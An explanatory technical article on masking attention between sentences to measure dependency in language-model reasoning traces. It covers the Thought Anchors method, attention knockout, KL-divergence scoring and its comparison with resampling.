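# Masking attention between sentences to test dependency in reasoning traces

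## Reasoning traces, attention and direct effects

Attention masking between sentences tests whether one sentence in a language model's written reasoning depends on an earlier one. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace can run to hundreds of sentences. To test a pair of sentences, a researcher stops the model from attending to the earlier one (the source sentence) and measures how the model's predictions for the words of the later one (the target sentence) change. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Thought Anchors*, a paper about which steps of a trace influence the rest.

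A large change suggests that the target depends on the source. The strength of that inference depends on how these models pass information from one word to another.

### From tokens to sentences

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which makes the results positive and makes them sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model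 again on the longer text. The model produces a reasoning trace in the same way, so each sentence in the trace becomes part of the input for all the later ones.

The traces in *Thought Anchors* come from R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Bogdan and colleagues picked ten mathematics questions that the model gets right between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A trace of that length has nearly nine million pairs of tokens, too many to inspect, but only about ten thousand pairs of sentences, which fit in a grid.

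Bogdan and colleagues argue for working with sentences because a sentence is more coherent than a token and often coincides with a single step of reasoning, whereas a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps. Still, the unit is the researcher's choice, since no component of the network corresponds to a sentence. Everything described below happens between tokens, and researchers average the results to get a figure for each pair of sentences. When one sentence contains two steps, as in "x is 3, which makes 2x equal to 6", the average cannot separate them.

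### How attention moves information

These models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers (48 of them in the DeepSeek model), and each layer adds something to it twice:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

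Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention step, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a small feedforward network. Researchers call $x_i^{\ell}$ the residual stream because each component adds to it instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at position $i$ into the logits for the token at position $i+1$.

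The feedforward network handles each position separately. Attention is the only component that takes in information from other positions, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in an earlier draft of their textbook. Masking is attractive because it cuts the only link between two positions within a layer.

Attention works as follows. From the vector at each position, the model computes three shorter vectors by multiplying it with three learned matrices. They are the query, the key and the value. The model takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token it can see, which gives a high score where the two vectors point the same way. It divides the scores by the square root of the vectors' length $d_k$, to keep them in a manageable range, and passes them through a softmax. The results are the attention weights, and the output is the sum of the value vectors, each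 multiplied by its weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

An attention head is one such computation. A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, then joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix to get $a_i$. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. The DeepSeek model has 40 per layer, or 1,920 in all.

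The sum runs only over positions up to $i$, because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to it. The transformer enforces this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position before the softmax, which makes those weights exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as a probability vector over the earlier tokens that a given token reads from. Researchers who mask attention do the same to positions that the model could ordinarily attend to.

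While a model is writing, it has to run once for each new token. Once the text exists, a single run over all of it (a forward pass) gives the prediction at every position. Developers use this in training. They feed the model a real text instead of its own predictions, and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, a practice known as teacher forcing. A researcher can do the same with a finished trace. Because each prediction depends only on the tokens up to that position, it is the same one the model made when it originally wrote the trace.

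Running the model again on the same trace, with attention to an earlier sentence blocked, gives a second set of predictions to compare with the first. Because the text is identical in both passes, the comparison measures how blocking attention changes the probabilities at each point in the existing text. It cannot show what the model would have written if the earlier sentence had been missing.

### Why attention weights do not settle the matter

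Reading off the attention weights would be much simpler than running a second pass, but it assumes that a later sentence depends on any earlier sentence it attends to heavily.

A token with a large attention weight can still have little effect on a head's output, because its contribution is its weight times its value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long. Later layers may also ignore or cancel what a head adds to the residual stream. And because the softmax forces the weights to sum to one, a head must assign weight even when no earlier token is useful. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) reports a pronounced bias towards the first position in the older model GPT-2,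 and connects it with earlier work on "attention sinks", positions that receive this surplus weight.

A token's vector also soon comes to contain information about other tokens. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through trees, each given as a list of connections between pairs of tokens, A and B. They then trained a simple classifier to recover the whole pair from the vector at B. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it, because a single attention head had copied A into B's position. Any later token that attends to B can therefore pick up A as well. In a large model with dozens of layers, attention weight on a sentence may reflect information copied into that sentence's positions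 from elsewhere in the text.

Attention weights still carry some information about influence. Bogdan and colleagues identified heads that concentrate their attention on a few sentences, and found that the sentences these heads attend to most also tend to have more influence on later ones when the model rewrites the trace from that point. The rank correlation was positive but weak (0.22), and they note that attention weights "do not measure causality". Measuring causality requires an experiment that changes something and observes the result. Jurafsky and Martin explain the logic of one such experiment, ablation. If researchers knock out a supposed cause, they should expect the effect to disappear.

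### Total, direct and indirect effects

An intervention measures an effect, but there is more than one kind of effect to measure. Take a trace of three sentences:

1. x is 3.
2. So 2x is 6.
3. So 2x plus x is 9.

The first sentence affects the third in two ways. It supplies the x that the third sentence adds, and it determines the 2x in the second sentence, which the third also uses. If somebody changes the first sentence to "x is 4", the result depends on what happens to the second.

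| Effect measured | x | 2x | Sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original trace) | 3 | 6 | 9 | |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 12 | +3 |
| Direct | 4 | 6 | 10 | +1 |
| Indirect | 3 | 8 | 11 | +2 |

The total effect is the change when everything downstream adjusts, including the second sentence. The direct effect is the change when the second sentence stays at "2x is 6" and only the x that the third sentence takes directly from the first is different. The indirect effect is the change when the third sentence keeps its old x but the second sentence takes the value it would have had if x were 4.

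The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the third sentence adds 2x and x. If it multiplied them instead, the original result would be 18, the total effect 14, and the direct and indirect effects 6 each. So in general, subtracting one effect from the total does not give the other.

The numbers also depend on what replaces the original sentence. In the table, a 4 replaces a 3, whereas masking makes the first sentence unavailable without substituting another value.

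Whether an effect is direct depends on what counts as the intermediate. In the table, the intermediate is the wording of the second sentence. A forward pass over a finished trace holds that wording fixed, but not the vectors inside the model. While the model processes "So 2x is 6", its attention heads can copy the fact that x is 3 into the residual stream at those positions, much as Brinkmann and colleagues' small model copied A into B. When the model processes the third sentence, it can then get the value of x from those positions without attending to the first sentence. This route is part of the direct effect if the intermediate is the second sentence's wording, which never changed, but it is indirect if the intermediate is the internal state of that sentence's tokens.

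Bogdan and colleagues say that rewriting the trace from a chosen sentence onward measures total effects, while masking attention aims to isolate direct ones. The example shows that anyone who claims to isolate direct effects has to specify whether they include effects of information that travels through relay tokens, the positions that pick it up and pass it on. That question underlies much of the argument about the method.

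### The origin in attention knockout

Cutting attention links to trace how a model uses its input comes from work on factual recall. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They used a method they called attention knockout, which blocks the prompt's last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. They applied it to about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and a similar number for a larger model, GPT-J.

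A knockout again sets attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of a layer. If a head's weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the researcher blocks the first token, the softmax gives the other two weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A knockout therefore also raises the weights on the remaining tokens.

Geva and colleagues blocked attention in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), moved the window up through the model, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the drop occurring in earlier layers. They concluded that information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token first, and the answer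 reaches it from the subject later. Attention weights alone could not have established this order, because they don't show how the answer changes when a link is removed.

They blocked a window of layers because, if only one layer is blocked, information may already have passed between the two positions in an earlier layer. A window reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Geva and colleagues replied that a link is still critical if removing it does serious damage, even if some information gets past the block. This is fair, but it only supports the positive findings. When a knockout has little effect, the information may have been unimportant or may have arrived by another path.

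Later work supports the basic result but complicates its interpretation. Endy and colleagues applied knockout to GPT-2 and to the Mamba models, which do not use standard attention but whose operations can take a similar mathematical form. Blocking the subject in the later-middle layers made the correct answer less likely in all of them. In one family, however, blocking the last token's link to itself near the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer close to 1, and the researchers had no explanation. Blocking can evidently change a prediction greatly for reasons other than the loss of needed information, and a measure of only the size of the change would not distinguish these cases.

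Models may also differ in the route facts take through them. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that the early feedforward networks contributed most to gathering facts about the subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) knocked out whole components and found that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than feedforward networks. The DeepSeek model in *Thought Anchors* is also based on Qwen, so results about GPT-2's internal routes are a poor guide to it, even though the same intervention works on both.

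Geva and colleagues cut attention links to the final token of a short prompt, in a band of layers. *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan and colleagues, applies the same intervention at a larger scale. It blocks all later tokens from attending to a whole sentence, in every layer and head, and measures the effect on each later sentence of a trace thousands of tokens long.

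## How a sentence is masked and later sentences are scored

The method takes a finished trace and runs the model over it repeatedly, without generating any new text:

1. Split the trace into sentences and note which token positions each one occupies.
2. Run the model once over the prompt and the trace with nothing masked, and keep its predicted probabilities for every token. This is the baseline pass.
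3. Pick a source sentence. Stop every later token from attending to it, in all layers and heads, and run the model over the same text again.
4. At each later token, compute the KL divergence between the baseline prediction and the new one.
5. Average these values within each later sentence. The result is that sentence's dependency score on the source.
6. Go back to step 3 with another source, until every sentence has had its turn.

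The scores fill a matrix with a column for each source and a row for each target. Half of it stays empty, since no sentence can depend on a later one.

One masked pass scores every target for a given source, so the number of passes grows with the number of sentences, not the number of pairs. An average *Thought Anchors* trace has 144 sentences. The last has no later sentence to affect, so 143 masked passes and one baseline pass score all 10,296 source-target pairs. Sentences in the question can also be sources, and each adds one pass. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) include them in their count in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

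A masked pass can start at the source sentence's first token if the keys and values for the earlier text are stored from the baseline pass. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) do this in *OBC-Prune*, where they use the method to decide which weights to keep when they shrink a reasoning model. The stored values remain valid because tokens never attend forwards, so the mask cannot change anything before the source. If the sentences are of similar length, this saves about half the computation.

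The unit used in step 1 can vary. Nguyen and colleagues split their traces at paragraph breaks, although they call the pieces sentences, and Wei and colleagues let the user choose the unit. Paragraph scores and sentence scores are different quantities, even when the rest of the procedure is identical.

### The mask

Suppose the source $s$ occupies positions $a_s$ to $b_s$, and let $z_{ij}$ be the attention score of token $i$ for token $j$, meaning the scaled dot product of query and key before the softmax. The full mask replaces the scores as follows, in every head of every layer:

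$$\tilde z_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } a_s \le j \le b_s \text{ and } i > b_s \\ z_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition $i > b_s$ means that the source's own tokens can still attend to one another. Only the tokens after it lose access.

The same operation can be applied to any tokens in any kind of text. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) applies the same replacement during training to randomly chosen tokens. Nguyen and colleagues write the mask as a table with a 1 where one token may attend to another and a 0 where it may not, and they change the relevant entries to 0. A 0 in that table corresponds to a score of minus infinity. Setting the score itself to 0 would not block attention, because $e^0$ is 1 and the token would still receive a share.

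Applying the mask before the softmax matters because it keeps the sum of the weights at 1. In the previous section's example, masking the first of three tokens, the source, changed the weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If a researcher instead set the first weight to zero after the softmax, the other two would stay at 0.3 and 0.2, and the weights would sum to only 0.5.

The two procedures give different outputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the three value vectors be the single numbers 10, 2 and 4:

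| | Weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Masked before the softmax | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Zeroed after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.4 |

Zeroing the attention weight after the softmax removes the source's value but leaves its score in the total that the softmax divides by, so the source still affects the output by reducing the weights on all other tokens.

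Wei and colleagues derive the general rule for masking before the softmax. Each remaining weight grows by the same factor, one divided by whatever share of the attention the source did not have:

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k=a_s}^{b_s} \alpha_{ik}}$$

If the source sentence received 98% of a head's attention, masking it multiplies the remaining weights by 50, and the tokens that received the other 2% now make up the head's entire output. This scaling is exact only while the queries and keys are the same as in the baseline pass. Under a full mask, they are the same in the first layer, but from the second layer on the residual stream has changed, so the attention scores change too.

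### Why a full mask amounts to deletion

Because of how the layers work, a full mask has the same effect on later tokens as deleting the source sentence from the text, if those tokens keep their original position numbers.

Say the source occupies positions 101 to 130. In run A, the model processes the whole text under a full mask. In run B, it processes the text with the source deleted and the remaining tokens not renumbered, so token 131 comes right after token 100. The claim is that every token outside the source has the same vector in both runs, at every layer.

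Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is and, in some models, on its position number. Both are the same in the two runs.

In the first layer, tokens 1 to 100 can't attend to anything after them, so the source makes no difference to them in either run. Token 131 starts from the same vector in both runs, which gives it the same query and the same scores for tokens 1 to 100 and for itself. In run A it also has thirty scores of minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, these add nothing to the softmax's total, and the values that go with them add nothing to the output. In run B those thirty terms don't exist. For any token $i$ after the source, then, each head computes the same thing in both runs:

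$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{\substack{j \le i \\ j \notin s}} \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i,\; k \notin s} e^{z_{ik}}}\; v_j$$

The feedforward network works on one position at a time. It receives the same vector in both runs and returns the same output.

The second layer therefore starts from identical vectors at every position outside the source. The argument needed nothing else, so it applies again there, and again at each layer up to the last. The final vectors match, and so do the logits that the model computes from them. (Real software may produce tiny differences through rounding.)

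Run A still computes vectors for the source's tokens, but no token outside the source can use them. The derivation also shows that the mask must be applied before the softmax and in every layer. Zeroing weights after the softmax leaves the source in the denominator. If one layer is left unmasked, later tokens can pick up information about the source there, and the two runs no longer start from the same vectors from the next layer on.

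Ordinarily, deleting a sentence gives every later token a lower position number. This can change attention scores because the DeepSeek model, like most current models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so a score depends partly on the distance between two tokens. If token 131 becomes token 101, its distance from token 50 falls from 81 to 51. Distances between tokens on the same side of the cut don't change. Deleting the sentence but keeping the remaining tokens' original position numbers is exactly equivalent to masking it, and makes each pass slightly shorter.

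In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a course project on how models reason about invented criminal cases, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz removed each source sentence instead of masking it, which is simpler. They wrote that the two methods differ only in the positional embeddings of later tokens, but there is one more difference.

The model predicts each token from the position before it, so it predicts token 131, the first after the source, from position 130, the source's last token. The mask doesn't change that position, so the prediction for token 131 is identical to the one in the baseline pass. If the researcher deletes the source instead, the model has to predict token 131 from position 100, which has no information about the source. In the earlier example, "x is 3. So 2x is 6. So 2x plus x is 9," a model with the second sentence masked predicts the first word of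 the third from the full stop after the 6, where it can still attend to the second sentence. After a deletion, it predicts that word from the full stop after the 3.

The exception affects one prediction, and only when the target directly follows the source. Sentences in the *Thought Anchors* traces average about 29 tokens, so this is about 3% of the predictions in a target of average length, but 20% in a five-token target.

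*Thought Anchors* originally described the intervention, in June 2025, as suppressing attention to a sentence. The October 2025 revision, as Wei and colleagues summarise it, allows either that or removing the sentence from the input. Removing the sentence is more practical because it needs only the model's output probabilities and no access to its attention heads. By the argument above, the two methods are nearly the same intervention, so results from one should largely carry over to the other. The two methods differ in the distances between tokens on either side of the cut and in the first token of the next sentence.

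### Pairwise and partial masks

A full mask stops every later token from attending to the source sentence, including the tokens between the source and the target. Two other designs block less of this attention.

A pairwise mask stops only the target's tokens from attending to the source. In the mask formula, the condition $i > b_s$ becomes $a_t \le i \le b_t$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the first and last positions of the target. The sentences in between attend to the source as usual. Either kind of mask can also be partial, applying only in some layers or heads.

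| Mask | Tokens blocked from the source | Layers and heads | Equivalent to deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All later tokens | All | Yes, if position numbers stay the same |
| Pairwise | The target's tokens | All | Only if no sentence lies in between |
| Partial | All later tokens or the target's | Some | No |

Geva and colleagues used pairwise, partial knockouts to study factual recall. They blocked attention only from the prompt's last token to selected earlier tokens, and only within a window of layers.

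In the three-sentence example, let "x is 3" be the source and "So 2x plus x is 9" the target. Under a full mask, the middle sentence, "So 2x is 6", cannot attend to the source, so its vectors cannot contain anything copied from there. The model could still work out x by halving the 6. Under a pairwise mask, the middle sentence attends to the source as normal, so the target may still pick up the value of x from the middle sentence's vectors. Under a partial mask on layers 20 to 30, for example, the target can attend to the source directly in layers 1 to 19.

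In the terms of the previous section, a full mask measures the direct effect when the intermediate is the wording of the sentences in between, while a pairwise mask measures it when the intermediate is their internal state. *Thought Anchors* uses the full mask, so its scores measure the first of these effects.

If the baseline keys and values are stored, pairwise masks and full masks require about the same amount of computation. Each pairwise mask serves a single target, so the average trace needs 10,296 of them instead of 143. However, everything before the target is unchanged, so each run recomputes only the target's own tokens, around 29 of them, for a total of roughly 300,000 token computations across the whole matrix. Full masks also require roughly 300,000, since each of the 143 passes recomputes about half of the trace's 4,208 tokens. The main disadvantages of the pairwise version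 are the extra programming effort and the overhead of many small runs.

Partial masks can take less computation than either. Wei and colleagues tried one that needs only one full pass. They took the stored scores and values from one layer, removed the source's contribution there, rescaled the other weights by the rule above, and sent the result to the output through a small network that skips the remaining layers. They call this an approximation because deleting a sentence would also change the keys and values of later sentences, which they leave at their baseline values.

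To test the one-layer mask, they deleted up to a fifth of the earlier sentences, choosing those that a method ranked as most important to a given target, and recorded how much less probable the target became. A method that finds the right sentences produces a larger drop. They tested four reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even with the best choice of layer and some extra training for the small network, the one-layer mask scored between 35% and 61% of what their implementation of the *Thought Anchors* method scored. The shortcut past the remaining layers could account for much of the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. Still, the result suggests that a partial mask, which takes less computation, is a poor substitute for a full one for predicting the effect of deletion.

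### From two predictions to one number

After a baseline pass and a masked pass, the researcher has two probability distributions for each later token. Call them $p_i$ and $\tilde p_i$, where $i$ is the position of the token that the model is predicting. The KL divergence between them is a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \tilde p_i) = \sum_v p_i(v) \ln \frac{p_i(v)}{\tilde p_i(v)}$$

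Each term compares one token's two probabilities and weights the comparison by the token's baseline probability. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

Imagine a vocabulary of two tokens. If the baseline prediction is (0.9, 0.1) and the masked one is (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226 \text{ nats.}$$

If the baseline is (0.99, 0.01) and the masked prediction is (0.98, 0.02), the same calculation gives 0.003. The second token's probability doubles, but this has little effect on the result because the token was so unlikely to begin with.

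The order of the two distributions matters. Nguyen and colleagues put the baseline first, as here. With the masked prediction first, the 0.226 would be 0.311. The result is never negative in either order, so it doesn't show whether the mask made the model more or less sure of the token in the trace. A mask that moved the prediction from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.311 even if the first token were the one in the trace, so that the model had become better at predicting it. Wei and colleagues avoid this in their method, AttriCoT, by recording the change in the log probability of the actual text.

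The simplest dependency score for a target $t$ with $n_t$ tokens is the plain mean of its divergences:

$$D(s \to t) = \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{i \in t} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \tilde p_i)$$

Dividing by $n_t$ makes long and short sentences comparable, but it also dilutes an effect concentrated on a few tokens of a long sentence. If the mask changes one token by 0.226 nats and leaves the others unchanged, a five-token sentence scores 0.045 and a 29-token sentence scores 0.008.

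*Thought Anchors* specifies a different average. It takes the logarithm of each token's divergence before averaging:

$$D_{\log}(s \to t) = \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{i \in t} \ln \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \tilde p_i)$$

Suppose a target has two tokens, with the divergences of 0.226 and 0.003 from the examples above. The plain mean is 0.115. The logarithms are −1.49 and −5.77, and their mean is −3.63. Such scores are usually negative, and a score closer to zero means a stronger dependency. Raising *e* to the power of −3.63 converts the score back to nats, giving 0.027, less than a quarter of the plain mean.

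The choice of mean can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second source changes both tokens of this target by 0.05 nats. The first source ranks higher by the plain mean (0.115 against 0.05), but the second ranks higher by the logarithmic mean (0.05 against 0.027). This happens because the plain mean gives higher scores to large changes in a few tokens, while the logarithmic mean favors moderate changes in all of them.

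Divergences within a sentence can span several orders of magnitude, so without the logarithm a single volatile token can determine the score of a long sentence. But the content of a reasoning step is often in very few tokens. In "So 2x plus x is 9", the 9 depends on the value of x, while much of the rest follows from grammar and the pattern of the previous sentence. With logarithms, a drop in divergence from 0.0001 nats to 0.00000001 at one of those predictable tokens lowers the score as much as a drop from 1 nat to 0.0001 at the 9, even though the first drop has no practical importance.

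The logarithm is also undefined for the first token after the source, because the mask doesn't affect the prediction for that token and the divergence is therefore zero. An implementation has to leave the token out or substitute a small number, which can dominate the score. If the next sentence has five tokens, four of them with a divergence of 0.05, and the substitute for the first is 0.0000000001, the logarithmic mean corresponds to 0.0009 nats instead of 0.05. The plain mean would only fall to 0.04. The formula in Nguyen and colleagues avoids the problem because it starts with the prediction that the model makes at the first position after the source. Removing the sentence outright also avoids it, since the prediction for the first token then changes.

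Other users of the method compute the average in different ways. JeaniceK and colleagues followed the paper and averaged logarithms. Nguyen and colleagues take the plain mean over all the later tokens in the trace, which gives one number per source instead of one per pair, and then adjust it for the source's position. According to Wei and colleagues, the code that Bogdan and colleagues released also omits the logarithm, so running it gives a different score from the one in the paper.

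Wei and colleagues compared the two versions with their deletion test on GSM8K. The plain mean did better with all four models, by 6% to 7% on three and by 64% on Qwen3-8B. The test uses only how a method ranks the sources for each target. Taking the logarithm after averaging would not have changed that ranking, so the gap must come from taking it for each token before averaging.

This is decent evidence for the plain mean, but the test is not neutral between the two. It measures the average fall in the log probability of the target's tokens. If the model drew a token at random from its baseline prediction, the expected fall in that token's log probability is

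$$\sum_v p_i(v)\left[\ln p_i(v) - \ln \tilde p_i(v)\right],$$

which is the KL divergence. The plain mean is thus an estimate of the very quantity that the test records, and it would have been surprising if the logarithmic version had won. For a researcher who wants to know which sentences the text's probability depends on, that settles the matter in favour of the plain mean. It doesn't settle it for someone who cares whether a source affects a whole sentence or only one word of it.

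## The case that masking reveals direct dependence between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues argue that masking can isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another. They wanted to know which earlier sentences a given step of reasoning builds on, and two other methods in the same paper didn't fully answer this. Attention weights don't establish causation, and the heads they studied concentrate on sentences that nearly all the later text attends to, so the weights are a poor guide to the link between two particular sentences. Resampling gives a causal score for every pair, but that score measures the total effect, which includes effects that pass through other sentences.

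They also use resampling to check the masking scores, so the argument depends on how resampling works.

### How resampling scores a pair

To score a source sentence's influence on a target, the model writes the rest of the trace again many times, with and without the source:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the source, and have the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Cut the trace just before the source, and have the model continue 100 times. It now writes a new sentence in the source's place.
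3. Discard the continuations from step 2 whose new sentence means much the same as the source.
4. Search every remaining continuation for a sentence that means much the same as the target.
5. Take the share of continuations with a match when the source was kept, and subtract the share when it was replaced.

As a formula:

$$I(s \to t) = P(t \text{ appears} \mid s \text{ kept}) - P(t \text{ appears} \mid s \text{ replaced})$$

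A small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, decides what counts as the same meaning. Two sentences match if the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, is above 0.8. Bogdan and colleagues chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so step 3 discards about half of the replacements. (Their equation includes step 3, but their pseudocode leaves it out.)

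In one of their traces, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. Sentence 12, where the model plans to count the 4s in the units place, raises the probability of sentence 16, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. Scores can also be negative. Sentence 39, where the model adds up the 4s, lowers the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22.

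Resampling has the advantage that the model only continues text it could have written itself. *Thought Branches*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses resampling to test whether the reasons a model states for an action influence that action.

### What masking is supposed to add

The same trace shows a limit of resampling. In sentence 63, the model subtracts 98 from 187 and gets 89. (The right answer is 90.) In sentence 64, it writes that this is quite a large difference, and in sentence 65 it starts going through its steps again. According to the resampling scores, sentence 63 raises the probability of sentence 64 by 0.24 and of sentence 65 by 0.17, while sentence 64 raises the probability of sentence 65 by 0.32.

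If effects multiply along a chain, about 0.08 (0.24 times 0.32) of the 0.17 comes through sentence 64, leaving 0.09 for every other route. But that rule is a guess, and most pairs have many more sentences between them. The resampling scores can't separate these routes because a model that writes something else in place of sentence 63 also becomes less likely to write sentence 64, and both changes affect sentence 65 at once.

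Masking separates direct dependence from indirect dependence. The wording of sentence 64 stays unchanged while the model loses access to sentence 63, so any change in the predictions for sentence 65 must come from that loss. This fits the definition of a direct effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper on causal inference, provided that the intermediate is the wording of the sentences in between and not the model's internal state for them. In an Alignment Forum summary of their paper, Bogdan and Macar conclude that masking maps the logical structure of a trace more precisely than resampling alone.

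Masking is also statistically more precise. If 100 continuations keep the source sentence and 50 replace it, and about half of each group contain a match, the difference between the two match rates has a standard error of nearly 0.09. Bogdan and colleagues list four influences on one sentence of the page-number trace, all between 0.06 and 0.12, and chance could account for any one of them. They warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten of the replacements differ in meaning from the source. A masked pass involves no sampling, so repeating it gives the same score.

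Masking also takes far less compute than resampling. The continuations that keep sentence 12 are the same ones that replace sentence 13, so resampling needs one batch of 100 per sentence, or 14,400 continuations for a trace of 144 sentences. If each is about as long as the text it replaces, the model generates some 30 million tokens. When masking the same trace, the model processes only about 600,000 tokens and generates none.

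### Two assumptions

Bogdan and colleagues name two assumptions behind the masking score. The first is that the model's token predictions capture what a sentence means. KL divergence, however, compares only probabilities. Suppose the mask lowers the probability of "check" from 0.9 to 0.6 and "verify" gains the difference. The divergence is the same as if "19" had lost that much probability to "20", though only the second change would alter the reasoning.

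The second assumption is that masking doesn't push the model too far from the inputs it normally handles. With a sentence masked, a trace may contain conclusions without visible grounds, and the model's predictions could shift because the text has become strange, whether or not the target needed the masked sentence. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

They address both worries by comparing the masking scores with the resampling scores, which don't rely on either assumption because resampling compares sentences by meaning and doesn't hide any text from the model. If masking produced mostly noise, we wouldn't expect the two sets of scores to agree.

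Resampling, however, may miss the differences that matter most in mathematics. A small embedding model may well score the similarity of "so the answer is 19 bits" and "so the answer is 20 bits" above the 0.8 threshold, because they share almost all their words. Masking registers the change from 19 to 20 directly, so it could be right where the two methods disagree.

### How far the two measures agree

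The comparison covers all 20 traces in *Thought Anchors*, which are for problems from the MATH dataset. Bogdan and colleagues left out the part of each trace after the point where more than 98% of continuations reached the same answer. For each trace they computed the Spearman correlation between the two matrices, which is 1 if both rank the sentence pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

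In the June 2025 version of the paper, the correlation is positive in 19 of the 20 traces, with a mean of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, the mean is 0.34 (interval 0.27 to 0.40).

Masking and resampling do agree, but only weakly. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, 19 or more of the 20 would be positive about once in 50,000 tries. The traces come in pairs from the same problem, but that doesn't change the result much. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.20 means that the two methods agree on which of two random sentence pairs has the stronger link about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.34, they agree 62% of the time.

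Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. Noise does lower a correlation. By the usual correction, if half the variation in the resampling scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.28 would appear as 0.20. For a true correlation of 0.40 to appear as 0.20, noise would have to make up three quarters of the variation. Bogdan and colleagues could have estimated the noise by splitting the continuations into two halves and correlating the results, but they don't report doing so.

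The signs of the scores may also lower the correlation. A sentence that makes a later one much less likely has a large negative resampling score, but its masking score, like any KL divergence, can't be negative. If Bogdan and colleagues ranked the resampling scores with their signs, these strong links went to the bottom of the resampling ranking and possibly to the top of the masking ranking. They took absolute values when they compared resampling with attention, but they don't say whether they did so here.

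Their other point, that the methods measure different things, makes the result harder to interpret. A score that perfectly isolated direct effects should correlate only moderately with total effects, but so should a mediocre score. The overall correlation of 0.20 is therefore consistent with either. The correlation for nearby sentences is more informative, because they have few sentences between them to create indirect routes, so the total effect should be mostly direct. The correlation is higher for these pairs, as it should be if masking isolates direct effects.

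There is little outside evidence. In their project on legal reasoning, JeaniceK and colleagues saw very little overlap between the sentences that different importance measures ranked highest. They looked at a few cases by eye and used different models for different measures, so their result is only weak evidence against the agreement in *Thought Anchors*. Bogdan and colleagues ran the masking analysis on only one model, although they repeated their other analyses on a second, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

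### Could distance explain the agreement?

Two measures can correlate just because both are higher for sentences that are close together, even if they don't agree about any particular link. If each had a correlation of −0.45 with distance and they had nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be about 0.20.

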